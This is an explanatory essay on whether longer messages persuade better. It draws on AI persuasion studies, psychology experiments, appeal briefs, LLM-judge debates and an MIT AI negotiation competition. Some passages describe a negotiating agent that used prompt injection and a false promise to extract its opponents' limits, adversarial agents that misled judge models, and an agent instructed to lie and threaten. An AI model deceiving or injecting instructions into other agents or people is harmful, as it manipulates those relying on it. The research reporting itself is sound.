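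If each claim added 0.3 points, a cap that removed 25 claims should have reduced persuasion by about 7.5 points. The 2026 cap reduced it by 4.2, even though it also slowed the AI down. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that later claims add less than early ones.

The extra information came with more errors. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use evidence, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The errors look like a by-product of trying to say a lot, and they don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make information up, the share of false claims rose slightly but the model became no more persuasive.

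The 2025 experiments also compared conversations with single 200-word messages. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Conversations usually contain more than 200 words, but they also let the AI respond to what the other person has said, so sending one long message provides only part of the benefit.

### How long the effect lasts

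In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the debater and canvasser experiments to rate the positions again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

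The AI kept 14% of its persuasive effect, while the humans kept 5%. The AI's effect lasted better even though its long, instant messages may have left people little time to think of objections, and psychologists have found that opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner. Still, most of the AI's effect had faded within a year. This matters for a political campaign that starts in spring, though not for a buyer who needs the seller to agree this afternoon.

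In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a one-pound bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. The researchers didn't limit the length of its messages in this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether it needed to write at length. They also cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

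### Adding words to the same arguments

An older and much smaller experiment, reported in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985), came closer to changing length alone. In it, 120 American students read an interview in which a biology student argued against protecting the environment. The interview contained three arguments, each in either a long version, averaging about 160 words, or a short one, averaging about 80. The long versions had more detail but gave essentially the same information, and test readers had rated the long and short versions about equally strong.

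A week or two earlier, the students had listed facts they knew about environmental protection and things they had done for it. Among those who had listed the least, the long version shifted opinions by about 1.5 points more than the short one, on a 15-point scale. Among those who had listed the most, the difference was only about 0.1 points. Strong arguments instead persuaded these students more than weak ones did.

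Wood and colleagues propose that people who know little about a subject can't easily judge an argument, so they rely on a rule of thumb that long arguments are strong. Long arguments can also sway language models that act as judges. However, the evidence that length affects knowledgeable and less knowledgeable people differently is fairly thin. Each combination of knowledge, length and quality had only 8 to 14 students, and the overall test for this difference across the three knowledge groups was not statistically significant.

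The 2026 experiments show a similar but weaker pattern. The AI, which was wordier than the human persuaders, led them by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledgeable people may have learned something from the AI's extra claims, whereas Wood and colleagues' long versions contained hardly any new arguments.

### When more arguments persuade less

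How closely people read depends on more than their knowledge. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published an experiment on the effect of caring about the outcome. According to *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014), students considered a proposal for a new comprehensive exam at their university. Some read three strong arguments for the exam, including the claim that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. Others read nine specious arguments, including the claim that making only graduate students take the exam was like racial discrimination.

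Students who thought the exam might start the following year, and so had reason to care, were persuaded more by three strong arguments than by nine specious ones. Students who thought it would start in ten years were persuaded more by the nine, apparently because they noticed the number of arguments without examining them closely. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model predicts this difference. According to the model, people who are willing and able to think about a message respond mainly to its merits, while others rely more on simple cues such as its length or who wrote it.

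Other experiments have had more mixed results. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* summarises previous research as showing that more arguments tend to help persuade people who don't care much about an issue, while the effect on people who do care depends on how good the arguments are. Its own experiment gave students either three or nine arguments of moderate quality, and made some of them care by letting them vote on their final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant effect.

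Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found nearly the opposite of Petty and Cacioppo's result for people who didn't care. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two. Students who didn't expect to discuss it were swayed by whether they liked the writer, not by the number of arguments. Perhaps six arguments weren't enough to impress someone who was barely reading. Both experiments show that people who care can respond well to a longer message if its arguments are good.

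Most persuaders wouldn't knowingly use a specious argument, so Weaver and colleagues studied the more realistic mistake of adding true but weaker reasons to strong ones. They took a list of ten reasons to quit smoking from the US National Institutes of Health, which included both a lower risk of heart attack and better-smelling clothes. Some smokers read all ten reasons, and others read only the two strongest. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 on average, against 3.9 for those who read ten. In a similar test of reasons to vote with 107 students, the average intention to vote was 6.3 with three reasons and 5.5 with ten.

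Weaver and colleagues explain this by saying that readers average the strength of the reasons, while writers add it up. Suppose the van buyer mentions the worn clutch and the rival listings, which the seller would rate 9 and 8 out of 10 as reasons to lower the price. Adding a scratched wing mirror, rated only 2, raises the total from 17 to 19, so the buyer thinks the case has improved. But it lowers the average from 8.5 to 6.3, so a seller who averages will find the longer message less convincing.

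The experiments were small, and the smoking result rests on 34 smokers. In a third test, on reasons to exercise, only people who enjoy thinking hard preferred the shorter list. The others leaned slightly towards the longer one, but the difference wasn't reliable. The researchers also found that most people don't expect weak reasons to make a list less persuasive. When they asked 34 other people to choose the better anti-smoking campaign, 88% chose the list of ten, and the health officials who wrote it presumably thought the same. This gives some support to the idea that choosing what to omit takes skill, since most people in the experiment would have left the weak reasons in.

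Information that isn't an argument can also weaken a case. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Robert Lemley described what they called the dilution effect. When people predicted how someone would behave, irrelevant facts about that person made them rely less on the relevant ones. An experiment by Shanteau (1975) shows the effect with numbers. Participants knew that one box contained 70% white beads and 30% red, and that another contained the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, replacing each bead before drawing the next, and asked how likely that box was to be the mostly white one.

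After two white beads, the participants' average answer was 69%. The next two were one white and one red, which cancel out. In terms of likelihood ratios, the white bead multiplies the odds by 7/3 and the red one by 3/7, so together they multiply them by 1. The answer should have stayed the same, but it fell to 64%. After another red and white bead, it fell to 61%. The correct answer was 84% each time:

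odds = (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, or about 84%

A van buyer who sends good evidence about the clutch and then writes three sentences about their commute may make the evidence seem weaker. According to *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, part of this effect comes from an ordinary rule of conversation, described by Grice, that people say things because they are relevant. The seller therefore looks for meaning in the commute and gives it weight it doesn't deserve.

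Irrelevant details don't always weaken a case. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue that a detail affects how people judge someone by making that person seem more or less typical of their group. If a seller believes that careful buyers keep service records for their own cars, a buyer who mentions keeping them may seem more credible about the clutch, even though the records are irrelevant to it.

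These experiments suggest that cutting a message helps most when the reader is paying attention and the writer removes weak or irrelevant material. Cutting good arguments makes the message less persuasive to that reader. If the reader knows little or doesn't care, even padding may help, and cutting it could make the case look thin. A skilled persuader would therefore adjust the length to the reader.

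Participants in the 2026 experiments rated the unconstrained AI's arguments as stronger than the constrained AI's. If they had averaged the claims, they should have rated them as weaker, because the AI made 37 claims per conversation and some must have been weaker than others. Unlike the writer of a printed list, the AI could choose its claims in response to what each participant had just written, and participants were bad at spotting the false ones. The 2026 experiments also had thousands of participants, so they are a better guide to written political conversations than a test with 34 smokers. The older experiments are more useful for messages that an interested reader will go through point by point.

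### Talking more and looking like a leader

Length can affect what people think of a speaker even when it doesn't change their minds. In the environmental experiment, the speaker made the same three arguments in a long interview and a short one. Students rated the speaker's expertise at about 10.0 out of 15 after the long interview and 9.1 after the short one, a difference that was just statistically significant.

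The babble hypothesis, a similar idea from research on groups, holds that people come to see someone as a leader because of how much that person talks, regardless of what the person says. Neil MacLaren and colleagues examined it in *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020). Many earlier studies had found that talkative people tend to become leaders, but some experiments used unrealistic groups, limiting how people could communicate or what reliable information they had. Studies of more realistic groups didn't always account for the possibility that talkative people were also more intelligent, or had a role that required them to talk.

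MacLaren's team studied realistic groups, more than 30 of them according to the careers site Ladders, and compared how long each member spoke with how much the others saw that person as a leader. The team accounted for intelligence, personality and gender, and used a two-stage statistical method to separate the effect of speaking time from that of the traits and assigned roles that might lead someone to speak. Speaking time still had a direct effect on who emerged as leader. One of the researchers writes in Fisher College of Business' *Speaking Time and Leadership* that even ineffective or counterproductive talk can give an impression of good leadership if there is enough of it.

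In the lens model's terms, observers in these groups used length as a cue to ability, but they associated ability with saying more, contrary to the claim that brevity shows skill. This doesn't show that length is a valid cue, because the study measured who looked like a leader, and a group can follow its most talkative member into a bad decision. The group members were also working together, whereas in a negotiation each side is trying to get something from the other, and a short message may look firm.

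It is also hard to be sure that talking came first. The news site Silicon Canals points out that a group may give more speaking time to someone it already respects, by directing questions to that person or letting them interrupt. The statistical method reduces the problem but can't account for everything that happens in a live conversation. MacLaren told PsyPost, in *People who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (2021), that speaking time might matter only because it goes along with other behaviour, such as interrupting, posture or changes in vocal pitch. He also thought researchers might not yet have a good way to measure the content of what people say. If so, they could easily credit speaking time with the effect of good ideas.

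*Signaling with babble*, a later study by Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues, looked at more than 190 people in 38 teams working through a simulated climb of Mount Everest. People who spoke more again looked more like leaders, on average. The researchers also examined whether listeners interpret speaking time differently for men and women, and suggest that such a difference may contribute to gender bias in who becomes a leader. If so, the same amount of talking can raise one person's standing more than another's.

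## Opposing arguments before a judge

The persuaders in the political conversations had no opponent, so nobody challenged their false claims or mentioned what they had left out. In a courtroom or a formal debate, each side faces a rival with good reason to do both, and a third party decides between them. Suppose the buyer has bought the van, found it in poor condition and asked an adjudicator to order a refund. If the buyer's message leaves out that the seller offered a free inspection, the seller will bring it up. Weak complaints also become riskier, because the seller can devote the whole reply to the weakest of ten.

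A judge can take in only a limited amount of information. If each side made 37 checkable claims, as the unconstrained AI did in an average conversation, the judge would have 74 to weigh. Whoever sets the rules has to decide how much each side may say, and each side has to choose what to say within that limit.

### When the judge can take in only two points

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) model a listener who wants to side with whichever debater is supported by most of five equally important facts. The listener has time to hear only two of the facts. Both debaters know all five, but each mentions only those that help their own side, and neither can lie.

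In the van dispute, a mechanic might have checked the clutch, brakes, engine, tyres and bodywork. The buyer deserves a refund if at least three are faulty. Each part is either faulty or sound, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of findings. Glazer and Rubinstein judge a procedure by how many of the 32 lead to the wrong decision.

Suppose only the buyer speaks, and wins by proving any two faults. This gives the wrong result in the 10 cases where exactly two parts are faulty. The adjudicator can do better by putting the clutch, brakes and engine in one group and the tyres and bodywork in another, and asking for two faults from the same group. A buyer with three faults must have two in one group, so a deserving buyer always wins. A buyer with only two faults wins in the 4 cases where both are in the same group. The new rule for interpreting the two faults therefore cuts the mistakes from 10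 to 4 without the buyer saying any more.

The best procedure of all lets the buyer prove one fault and the seller answer with one sound part. The adjudicator then follows this rule:

| Buyer proves a fault in the | Seller wins only by proving the soundness of the |
|---|---|
| clutch | brakes |
| brakes | engine or bodywork |
| engine | tyres |
| tyres | brakes or bodywork |
| bodywork | clutch or tyres |

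This leads to 3 mistakes. For example, if only the clutch and brakes are faulty, the buyer mentions the clutch, the seller can't answer with the brakes, and the buyer gets an undeserved refund. Making both sides speak at the same time leads to an average of 5 mistakes.

The rule depends on what the seller's choice of answer reveals, since sound tyres help the seller's case as much as sound brakes. In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, a seller who has no winning answer to a complaint about the clutch mentions the first sound part on the list. If that part is the tyres, the brakes and engine must be faulty as well as the clutch, so the adjudicator can be certain that the buyer is right.

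Glazer and Rubinstein found that students at Tel Aviv University tended to choose the counterexample closest to their opponent's city. They asked 38 students to imagine an opponent who had proved that education in Bangkok was getting worse. The students had equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, but could mention only one. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that skipping the closest city looks like an admission that things are bad there too. The students were choosing replies rather than judging them, so their answers don't show how much a real audience would hold the omission against a speaker.

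Two replies of the same length can concede very different amounts. Someone judging a debater's skill would learn more from whether a short reply answers the opponent's last point than from its length.

Glazer and Rubinstein assume a limit of two proven faults only because listeners can't process everything. Three would be enough to settle every case correctly, so the model doesn't show that judges benefit from hearing less. Hearing both sides doesn't always help either. If the adjudicator can use only a simple rule, such as "answer a point with another from the same group", a debate leads to 7 mistakes, while hearing only the buyer and asking for two faults from the same group leads to 4.

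### Longer cases win more often

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. The poster awards a delta (Δ) to a challenger who succeeds. The poster is therefore both an opponent and the judge, and several challengers compete to persuade them.

The researchers paired each winning challenger with a losing one from the same discussion whose opening reply used similar words. They then tested how well different features of the text could identify the winner in 807 such pairs. Word count alone identified the winner in 60% of pairs when the researchers looked only at opening replies, and in 66% when they included everything the challenger wrote. The longer text was more likely to be the winner's, but length is only weak evidence of who won.

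In one pair, two challengers replied to a poster who had argued that drivers should be free to choose their own speed. The losing reply listed three quick objections, such as the difficulty of deciding what counts as reckless. The winning reply was longer and described how a driver doing 65 miles an hour would come up behind one doing 40, with barely time to react.

The 66% figure partly reflects how conversations develop. A poster who finds a challenger interesting will write back, which gives the challenger a reason to write more. Writing more replies helps only up to a point. Challengers who wrote five replies in an exchange with the poster succeeded about once in 3,000 attempts, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more succeeded.

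American appeal judges often say they prefer short arguments. In an appeal, the appellant, who lost in the lower court, submits a written brief asking the judges to reverse the decision, and the appellee submits one defending it. Alex Kozinski, a former chief judge of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, came very close to saying that brevity shows strength when he wrote that "when judges see a lot of words they immediately think: LOSER, LOSER."

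Sisk and Heise (2015), in *"Too Many Notes"?*, examined whether brief length was related to success in civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided between 2010 and 2013. They recorded 816 votes by individual judges, usually three to an appeal. The appellant's brief averaged 10,355 words when a judge voted for the appellant and 8,776 when the judge voted against. Appellants won about 34% of votes overall, but nearly 55% with briefs of 10,001 to 11,000 words and around 45% with briefs of 12,001 to 14,000. Every appellant whose brief was under 3,000 words lost. The association between longer briefs and success held after they allowed for the type of case, the lawyers' experience and whether the court heard oral argument.

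In *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020) extended the work to three federal appeals courts. They again found no evidence that shorter briefs were more persuasive, and some evidence that longer briefs from appellants were.

### Does the length do the winning?

A challenger who cares about the subject may write more and also look harder for evidence. If so, effort could explain both the length of a reply and its success. Winning replies on ChangeMyView contained more links and examples as well as more words, so the challengers who wrote them may have had more good points to make.

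To see what mattered besides length, Tan and colleagues cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Word count then predicted the winner no better than chance, but measures of how much a reply's vocabulary overlapped with the original post still predicted the winner in about 64% of pairs. Successful challengers used fewer of the poster's own content words, which suggests they introduced new information or a new perspective. They also included more links, even after the cuts.

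The winners therefore differed in ways unrelated to having more space. The extra space may also have helped, since cutting a reply short can remove its best example or its conclusion. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of the features they measured caused the success. They also note that padding a message doesn't automatically make it more convincing, and that a succinct phrase is sometimes more forceful.

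The difficulty of the case is a more serious problem for the appeals data. A lower court is more likely to have made a mistake in a complicated case, and explaining the mistake takes many words. Sisk and Heise think this is probably why appellants with longer briefs win more often, and call it absurd to suggest that length itself wins appeals. The appellees' briefs support this explanation. Losing appellees wrote 10,491 words on average and winning ones wrote 9,752, so both sides tended to write more in the cases that appellants won. If judges rewarded length itself, longer briefs should have helped appellees too, but they made no reliable difference in the main analysis. However, appellees with longer briefs did win more often in a separate analysis of published decisions, which tend to be the more important ones.

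Samaha and colleagues similarly suggest that an appellant's brief may be long because the lower court's decision has weaknesses that their data don't capture. They also cite earlier work finding that appellants who raised more issues were more likely to lose. An appellant might therefore do better by spending 10,000 words on two strong issues than on eight. But lawyers with no strong issue may raise every weak one they can find, so raising fewer wouldn't necessarily help them win.

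These findings don't make brief length a good measure of a lawyer's skill. Sisk and Heise measured experience by counting each lead lawyer's federal appeals over the previous ten years. Appellees with more experienced lawyers tended to do better, but the length of their briefs didn't matter in the main analysis. Brief length did matter for appellants, while their lawyers' experience made no reliable difference.

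### What length does to model judges

Language models can also judge arguments, and researchers can control the length of what these models read. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent neutrally explain the correct answer to a question while another forcefully defended a wrong one. An automated judge read both, chose between them and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer.

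Both agents had the same word limit, which the researchers raised from 30 to 300 in steps of 30. They tested five small models: a Llama model, Mistral 7B, Granite 3.2 8B, Phi-4 14B and Qwen 14B. The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. In each test, the same kind of model argued both sides and judged the result.

Agarwal and Khanna gave confident mistakes more weight than hesitant ones:

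confident misjudgment = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

Suppose a judge answers three questions correctly with 0.8 confidence each, and one incorrectly with 0.4 confidence. Its score is 0.4/2.8, or 14%, although it got 25% of the questions wrong. If its confidence were 0.8 in the wrong answer and 0.4 in each correct one, the score would be 0.8/2, or 40%. The researchers calculated confidence by combining the judge's own rating with the probability it assigned to its chosen answer.

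For most models, confident misjudgment was lowest when the limit was about 90 to 120 words. Above that, Mistral's score climbed again, Phi-4's stayed fairly low, and Llama's and Granite's had risen somewhat by 300 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers lack the detail to show which one is true, while long ones give the dishonest agent more room for emotional appeals.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. A lower score could mean that the judge made fewer mistakes or that it was less sure when it made them. The honest agent was also told to be neutral, whereas a real advocate with the truth on their side would usually try to persuade. Because both agents always had the same limit, the experiment can't show whether either would gain by writing more than the other.

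In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that read answers from five others before giving its own. Four of the five tried to answer correctly, normally with a one-sentence explanation, while the fifth deliberately argued for a wrong answer. The researchers lengthened only the fifth agent's argument, from one sentence to three paragraphs. They used Qwen2.5 7B for all the agents, then repeated the test with Qwen2.5 14B.

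The damage depended heavily on the questions. Some came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and included a passage that made the right answer clear. Others were difficult academic questions from MMLU-Pro, and still others tested whether the agent could decide when to use a software tool and which one.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy with one-sentence wrong argument | Accuracy with three-paragraph wrong argument |
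|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, gender, clear answer | 7B | 77.2% | 74.0% |
| BBQ, gender, clear answer | 14B | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| BBQ, race, clear answer | 7B | 85.8% | 82.7% |
| BBQ, race, clear answer | 14B | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, humanities | 7B | 38.0% | 35.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, humanities | 14B | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 14B | 69.3% | 68.1% |

On the clear BBQ questions, the deciding agent's accuracy fell by about 10 points when the 14B adversary's argument grew from 50–60 words to about 250. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by less than 3 points in every subject area for both models. Adding a second one-sentence adversary lowered the 14B model's accuracy on the clear BBQ questions by 16 to 18 points, more than lengthening the argument did.

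Surprisingly, the larger model's accuracy fell most where the evidence was clearest. In one example, a passage described a man who had just started counselling and an experienced female therapist who was able to help. The question asked who provided counselling. The adversary argued for five sentences that the passage didn't contain enough information, and the deciding agent agreed. Ko and colleagues give four examples of agents being misled, one for each kind of social pressure they studied, and in three of them the agent chooses an answer like "can't be determined". Perhaps a long argument works partly by giving a cautious model more reasons to doubt what it has read. This would also fit the finding that a longer argument hardly affected the 14B model's accuracy on BBQ questions where "unknown" was the right answer.

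Ko and colleagues didn't lengthen the honest agents' explanations to match the wrong argument. The deciding agent may have responded to the amount of detail in that argument, or to one answer being much longer than the other four. Giving all five agents three-paragraph explanations would help separate these possibilities.

Long arguments can also be harder for a model to assess, whichever side they support. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B to rank the arguments in written debates by strength. They compared the models' rankings with those from a formula that gives every argument the same starting score, then raises the score when other arguments support it and lowers it when others attack it. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model and the formula ranked the arguments identically, and 0 that their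 rankings were unrelated.

With simple instructions, the average correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.26 for the next quarter, 0.11 for the third and 0.24 for the longest. When the researchers gave the models three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, the correlations rose to between 0.63 and 0.69 and the disadvantage of long arguments almost disappeared. The difficulty therefore came at least partly from how the researchers had prompted the models. Also, the formula considers only which arguments support or attack which, so an excellent long argument that attracts many objections can get a low score. A model that ranks it highly isn't necessarily wrong.

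It is still unclear how far a long, wrong argument would sway a current model. The models in these three experiments all predate 2026, and many are small. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, but the 14B model's results show that capability doesn't guarantee resistance to long arguments. Ko and colleagues also tried o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, as the deciding agent. Its accuracy still fell sharply when most of the other agents were adversaries, though the researchers didn't test it with longer arguments. In Sanayei and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did worse than all four general-purpose models on one of the two sets of debates.

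### Winning the judge and informing the judge

A debater can win even when the judge reaches the wrong answer. Ko and colleagues' adversary was generally most effective with three paragraphs, which was also when the deciding agent was least accurate. The human evidence shows only which side won. A poster who awards a delta may have been right before changing their mind, and an appeal court can reverse a correct decision.

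For a debater who wants to win, the evidence mostly favours using the available space if there is something useful to add. For a judge who wants the truth, a moderate limit on both sides looks better, although the main evidence for this is the dip at 90 to 120 words in tests of five small models. Without a shared limit, these aims can easily conflict. If each side gains a little by writing more than the other, both will write as much as they can, which gives neither an advantage and leaves the judge with far more to read.

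The same limit can still be harder on one side. When Sisk and Heise were writing, a committee had proposed cutting the maximum length of federal appeal briefs from 14,000 words to 12,500. They warned that this might hurt appellants more, because appeal courts generally uphold lower courts' decisions and an appellant may need more space to overcome that tendency. The van buyer is in a similar position if the adjudicator will refuse a refund unless the buyer makes a convincing case.

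A judge can also save time by letting one side check the other. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a procedure that makes no mistakes in their model and requires proof of at most one fact. The buyer lists three parts as faulty, without proof, and the seller wins by proving that any one of them is sound. If the brakes are on the list, for example, a seller with a report showing that they are sound can win with one sentence and the report. A buyer with three real faults wins, while a buyer with fewer has to list a sound part, which the seller will point out. This works only if the seller knows the condition of every part and can prove it.

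## Bargaining: message length, firmness and failed deals

Bargainers decide the outcome themselves, without a judge. Either side can reject an offer and walk away, and a negotiation that ends without a deal is called an impasse. Anything the van buyer writes could bring a deal closer, but it could also show the seller how much more the buyer would pay.

Suppose the van is worth 4,400 pounds to the buyer in its present state, and a dealer would give the seller 3,800. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than they would be without a deal. If they discuss only the price, the buyer can gain only at the seller's expense, so the buyer has little reason to explain anything.

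The worn clutch changes this. A new one would save the buyer 600 pounds, but the seller's brother is a mechanic and could fit one for 200. Their gains are then:

buyer's gain = 4,400 − price (+ 600 with a new clutch)

seller's gain = price − 3,800 (− 200 with a new clutch)

| What the buyer does | Result | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 4,000 and says nothing else | 4,000, old clutch | 400 | 200 | 600 |
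| Asks about a new clutch | 4,300, new clutch | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Admits the van is worth 4,400 | 4,390, old clutch | 10 | 590 | 600 |
| Asks about a clutch and admits what everything is worth | 4,900, new clutch | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Offers 3,700 and refuses to move | No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The buyer who asks about the clutch pays 300 pounds more than the silent buyer but gains 700 pounds from the deal, while the silent buyer gains only 400. The seller also does better with the new clutch. Someone who compared only the prices would wrongly call the silent buyer the better negotiator.

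Asking is risky because it leaves the buyer better off than saying nothing only if the price with a new clutch stays below 4,600, and a seller who knows exactly what the clutch is worth to the buyer can push the price well above that. The buyer therefore wants to show that the clutch matters without revealing the most they would pay. This takes judgement, but the ten words "Would you fit a new clutch if I paid more?" are enough to start the trade.

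Negotiation researchers call talks "distributive" when they concern a single price and "integrative" when the parties can trade concessions across several issues. Brevity is much safer in distributive talks because there are no such trades to miss.

### The MIT competition

The largest body of evidence on bargaining between AI agents comes from a competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025), later published in *PNAS*, describes the competition, in which people from around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the main round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent faced every other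 agent in its round, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

The researchers had another model rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm instructions told the agent to be friendly and show empathy. Dominant ones told it to be firm and press its own interests, for example by opening with an ambitious offer. An agent could be both. The table shows how much more or less an agent typically earned if its instructions scored 50 points higher on one of these scales:

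| Negotiation | Ended in a deal | Average number of messages | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | 7.4 | +$6 | −$6 | No clear difference |
| Chair | 68% | 10.4 | +$3 | No clear difference | +$4 |
| Employment contract | 69% | 12.6 | +112 points | −33 points | +28 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | 19.9 | +226 points | −90 points | No clear difference |

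Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, even though they tended to accept worse terms. Dominant agents got better terms in two of the four negotiations.

An agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the price negotiations and only 500 points in the contract negotiations. Agents averaged about 1,900 points in the rental negotiation, which implies that those who made a deal earned about 2,700. An agent that raised its deal rate from 63% to 68% would gain an average of about 110 points per negotiation. It could then accept terms about 160 points worse in every deal and still match its original average.

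One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to lie, threaten and never show weakness. In a sample negotiation, it was selling a chair that a furniture store would have bought for $40. The buyer offered $120, the price of a similar chair at the store. The agent called this laughable and demanded $140, so the buyer left. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0", which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, did well by building rapport and then using whatever the other agent let slip.

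These are associations, because the researchers didn't assign warmth at random. Someone who thought to make an agent friendly may also have given it better advice about offers. The results may also depend on both sides being able to leave. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with rudeness.

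### Longer messages and longer conversations

The number of words per message and the number of messages need separate treatment because, in the competition, they were related to different traits. The researchers estimated that an agent with zero warmth and zero dominance wrote about 35 words per message, and one with maximum warmth wrote about 40. Dominance made no clear difference to message length, but raising it from 0 to 100 was associated with about four more messages in the conversation. Warmth made no clear difference to the number of messages.

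The agents most likely to reach deals therefore wrote slightly longer messages. This is weak evidence against brevity, because five words is a small difference and warmth and dominance together accounted for only 3% of the variation in message length. Warm agents also expressed thanks more often and asked more questions, so their extra words had content that could have helped keep the other side talking.

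Vaccaro and colleagues also found that longer conversations were more likely to end in impasse. This could be because difficult negotiations take longer, not because saying more prevents agreement. Two agents with compatible demands may reach a deal in four messages, while two whose demands are far apart may exchange offers for twenty messages before one gives up. In that case, ending the talks after six messages would make the failed negotiations shorter without producing any more deals.

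Dominance could also contribute to both the extra messages and the failed deals. When an agent refuses to concede, its opponent may try again, which adds messages, and may eventually leave. A fairer test would compare conversations after the same number of messages, with the two sides equally far apart. If agents that had written less by then went on to make more deals, brevity would look more useful.

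The competition ranked agents partly on how few messages they needed to reach an agreement. Anyone who used that ranking to test whether quick agents are more skilled would therefore be partly counting speed as skill.

An agent can also reach a deal quickly by giving too much away. "Inject+Voss", which came second for the amount it claimed in price negotiations, used prompt injection, a technique that tricks an AI agent into following an opponent's instructions. It asked opponents to list their offers, including their best and final one, and falsely promised that it wouldn't see the list. In one negotiation over the chair, the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120. Inject+Voss accepted $120 at once, and the conversation ended after four messages. The buyer could have bought a similar chair at the store for $120, so it gained nothing by negotiating.

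### Preparing at length in private

The overall winner of the competition, "NegoMate", wrote a long analysis before it negotiated. Its instructions required nine sections of preparation, on topics such as its goals, their order of importance and what the other side might want. It then had to summarize its strategy, including its planned concessions and the worst terms it would accept. Under the instructions, all this stayed hidden from the other agent.

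In a sample negotiation over the chair, the buyer opened at $80. NegoMate privately planned to go no lower than $100, then sent a 31-word reply that mentioned the chair's condition and original price and asked for a better offer. They eventually agreed on $100. Someone reading only the messages would have seen an agent writing at about the usual length. Across the competition, NegoMate earned the most points, came third for the total value it created with its opponents and made the second-best impression on them.

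This suggests that an agent can benefit from preparing at length while saying little, although NegoMate's results come from one set of instructions that differed from the others in many ways. GPT-4o-mini also doesn't reason privately unless instructed to, so it may have had more to gain from preparation than current models do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested more than 30 models in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* and found that letting them reason longer did not reliably improve their bargaining. Preparation may help an agent identify its priorities and limits, but continuing beyond that point may add little.

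### Silence between people

Human negotiators can use silence to think, but negotiation advice often treats it as a way to put pressure on the other side. *Silence Is Golden* (Curhan, Overbeck and colleagues, 2021) tested whether extended silence, defined as a pause of at least three seconds, works that way.

In recorded negotiations, silent pauses went along with more value created for both sides together. When researchers told some negotiators to use silence, the parties again created more value, which is better evidence that the pauses helped. Further experiments suggest that silence interrupts the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss and gives negotiators time to think about trades. Telling people to pause worked better than telling them to solve the problem together.

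The researchers found no sign that silence helped people claim a larger share, which counts against the idea that a quiet negotiator wins by intimidation. When the parties were very aware of a difference in status, silence created value only if the higher-status person used it.

A three-second pause is different from a short message. Someone can pause and then speak for two minutes, or send eight-word offers without stopping to think. In the van sale, a pause might help the buyer realise that the seller could replace the clutch, but the buyer would still have to ask about it.

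### Short is not the same as firm

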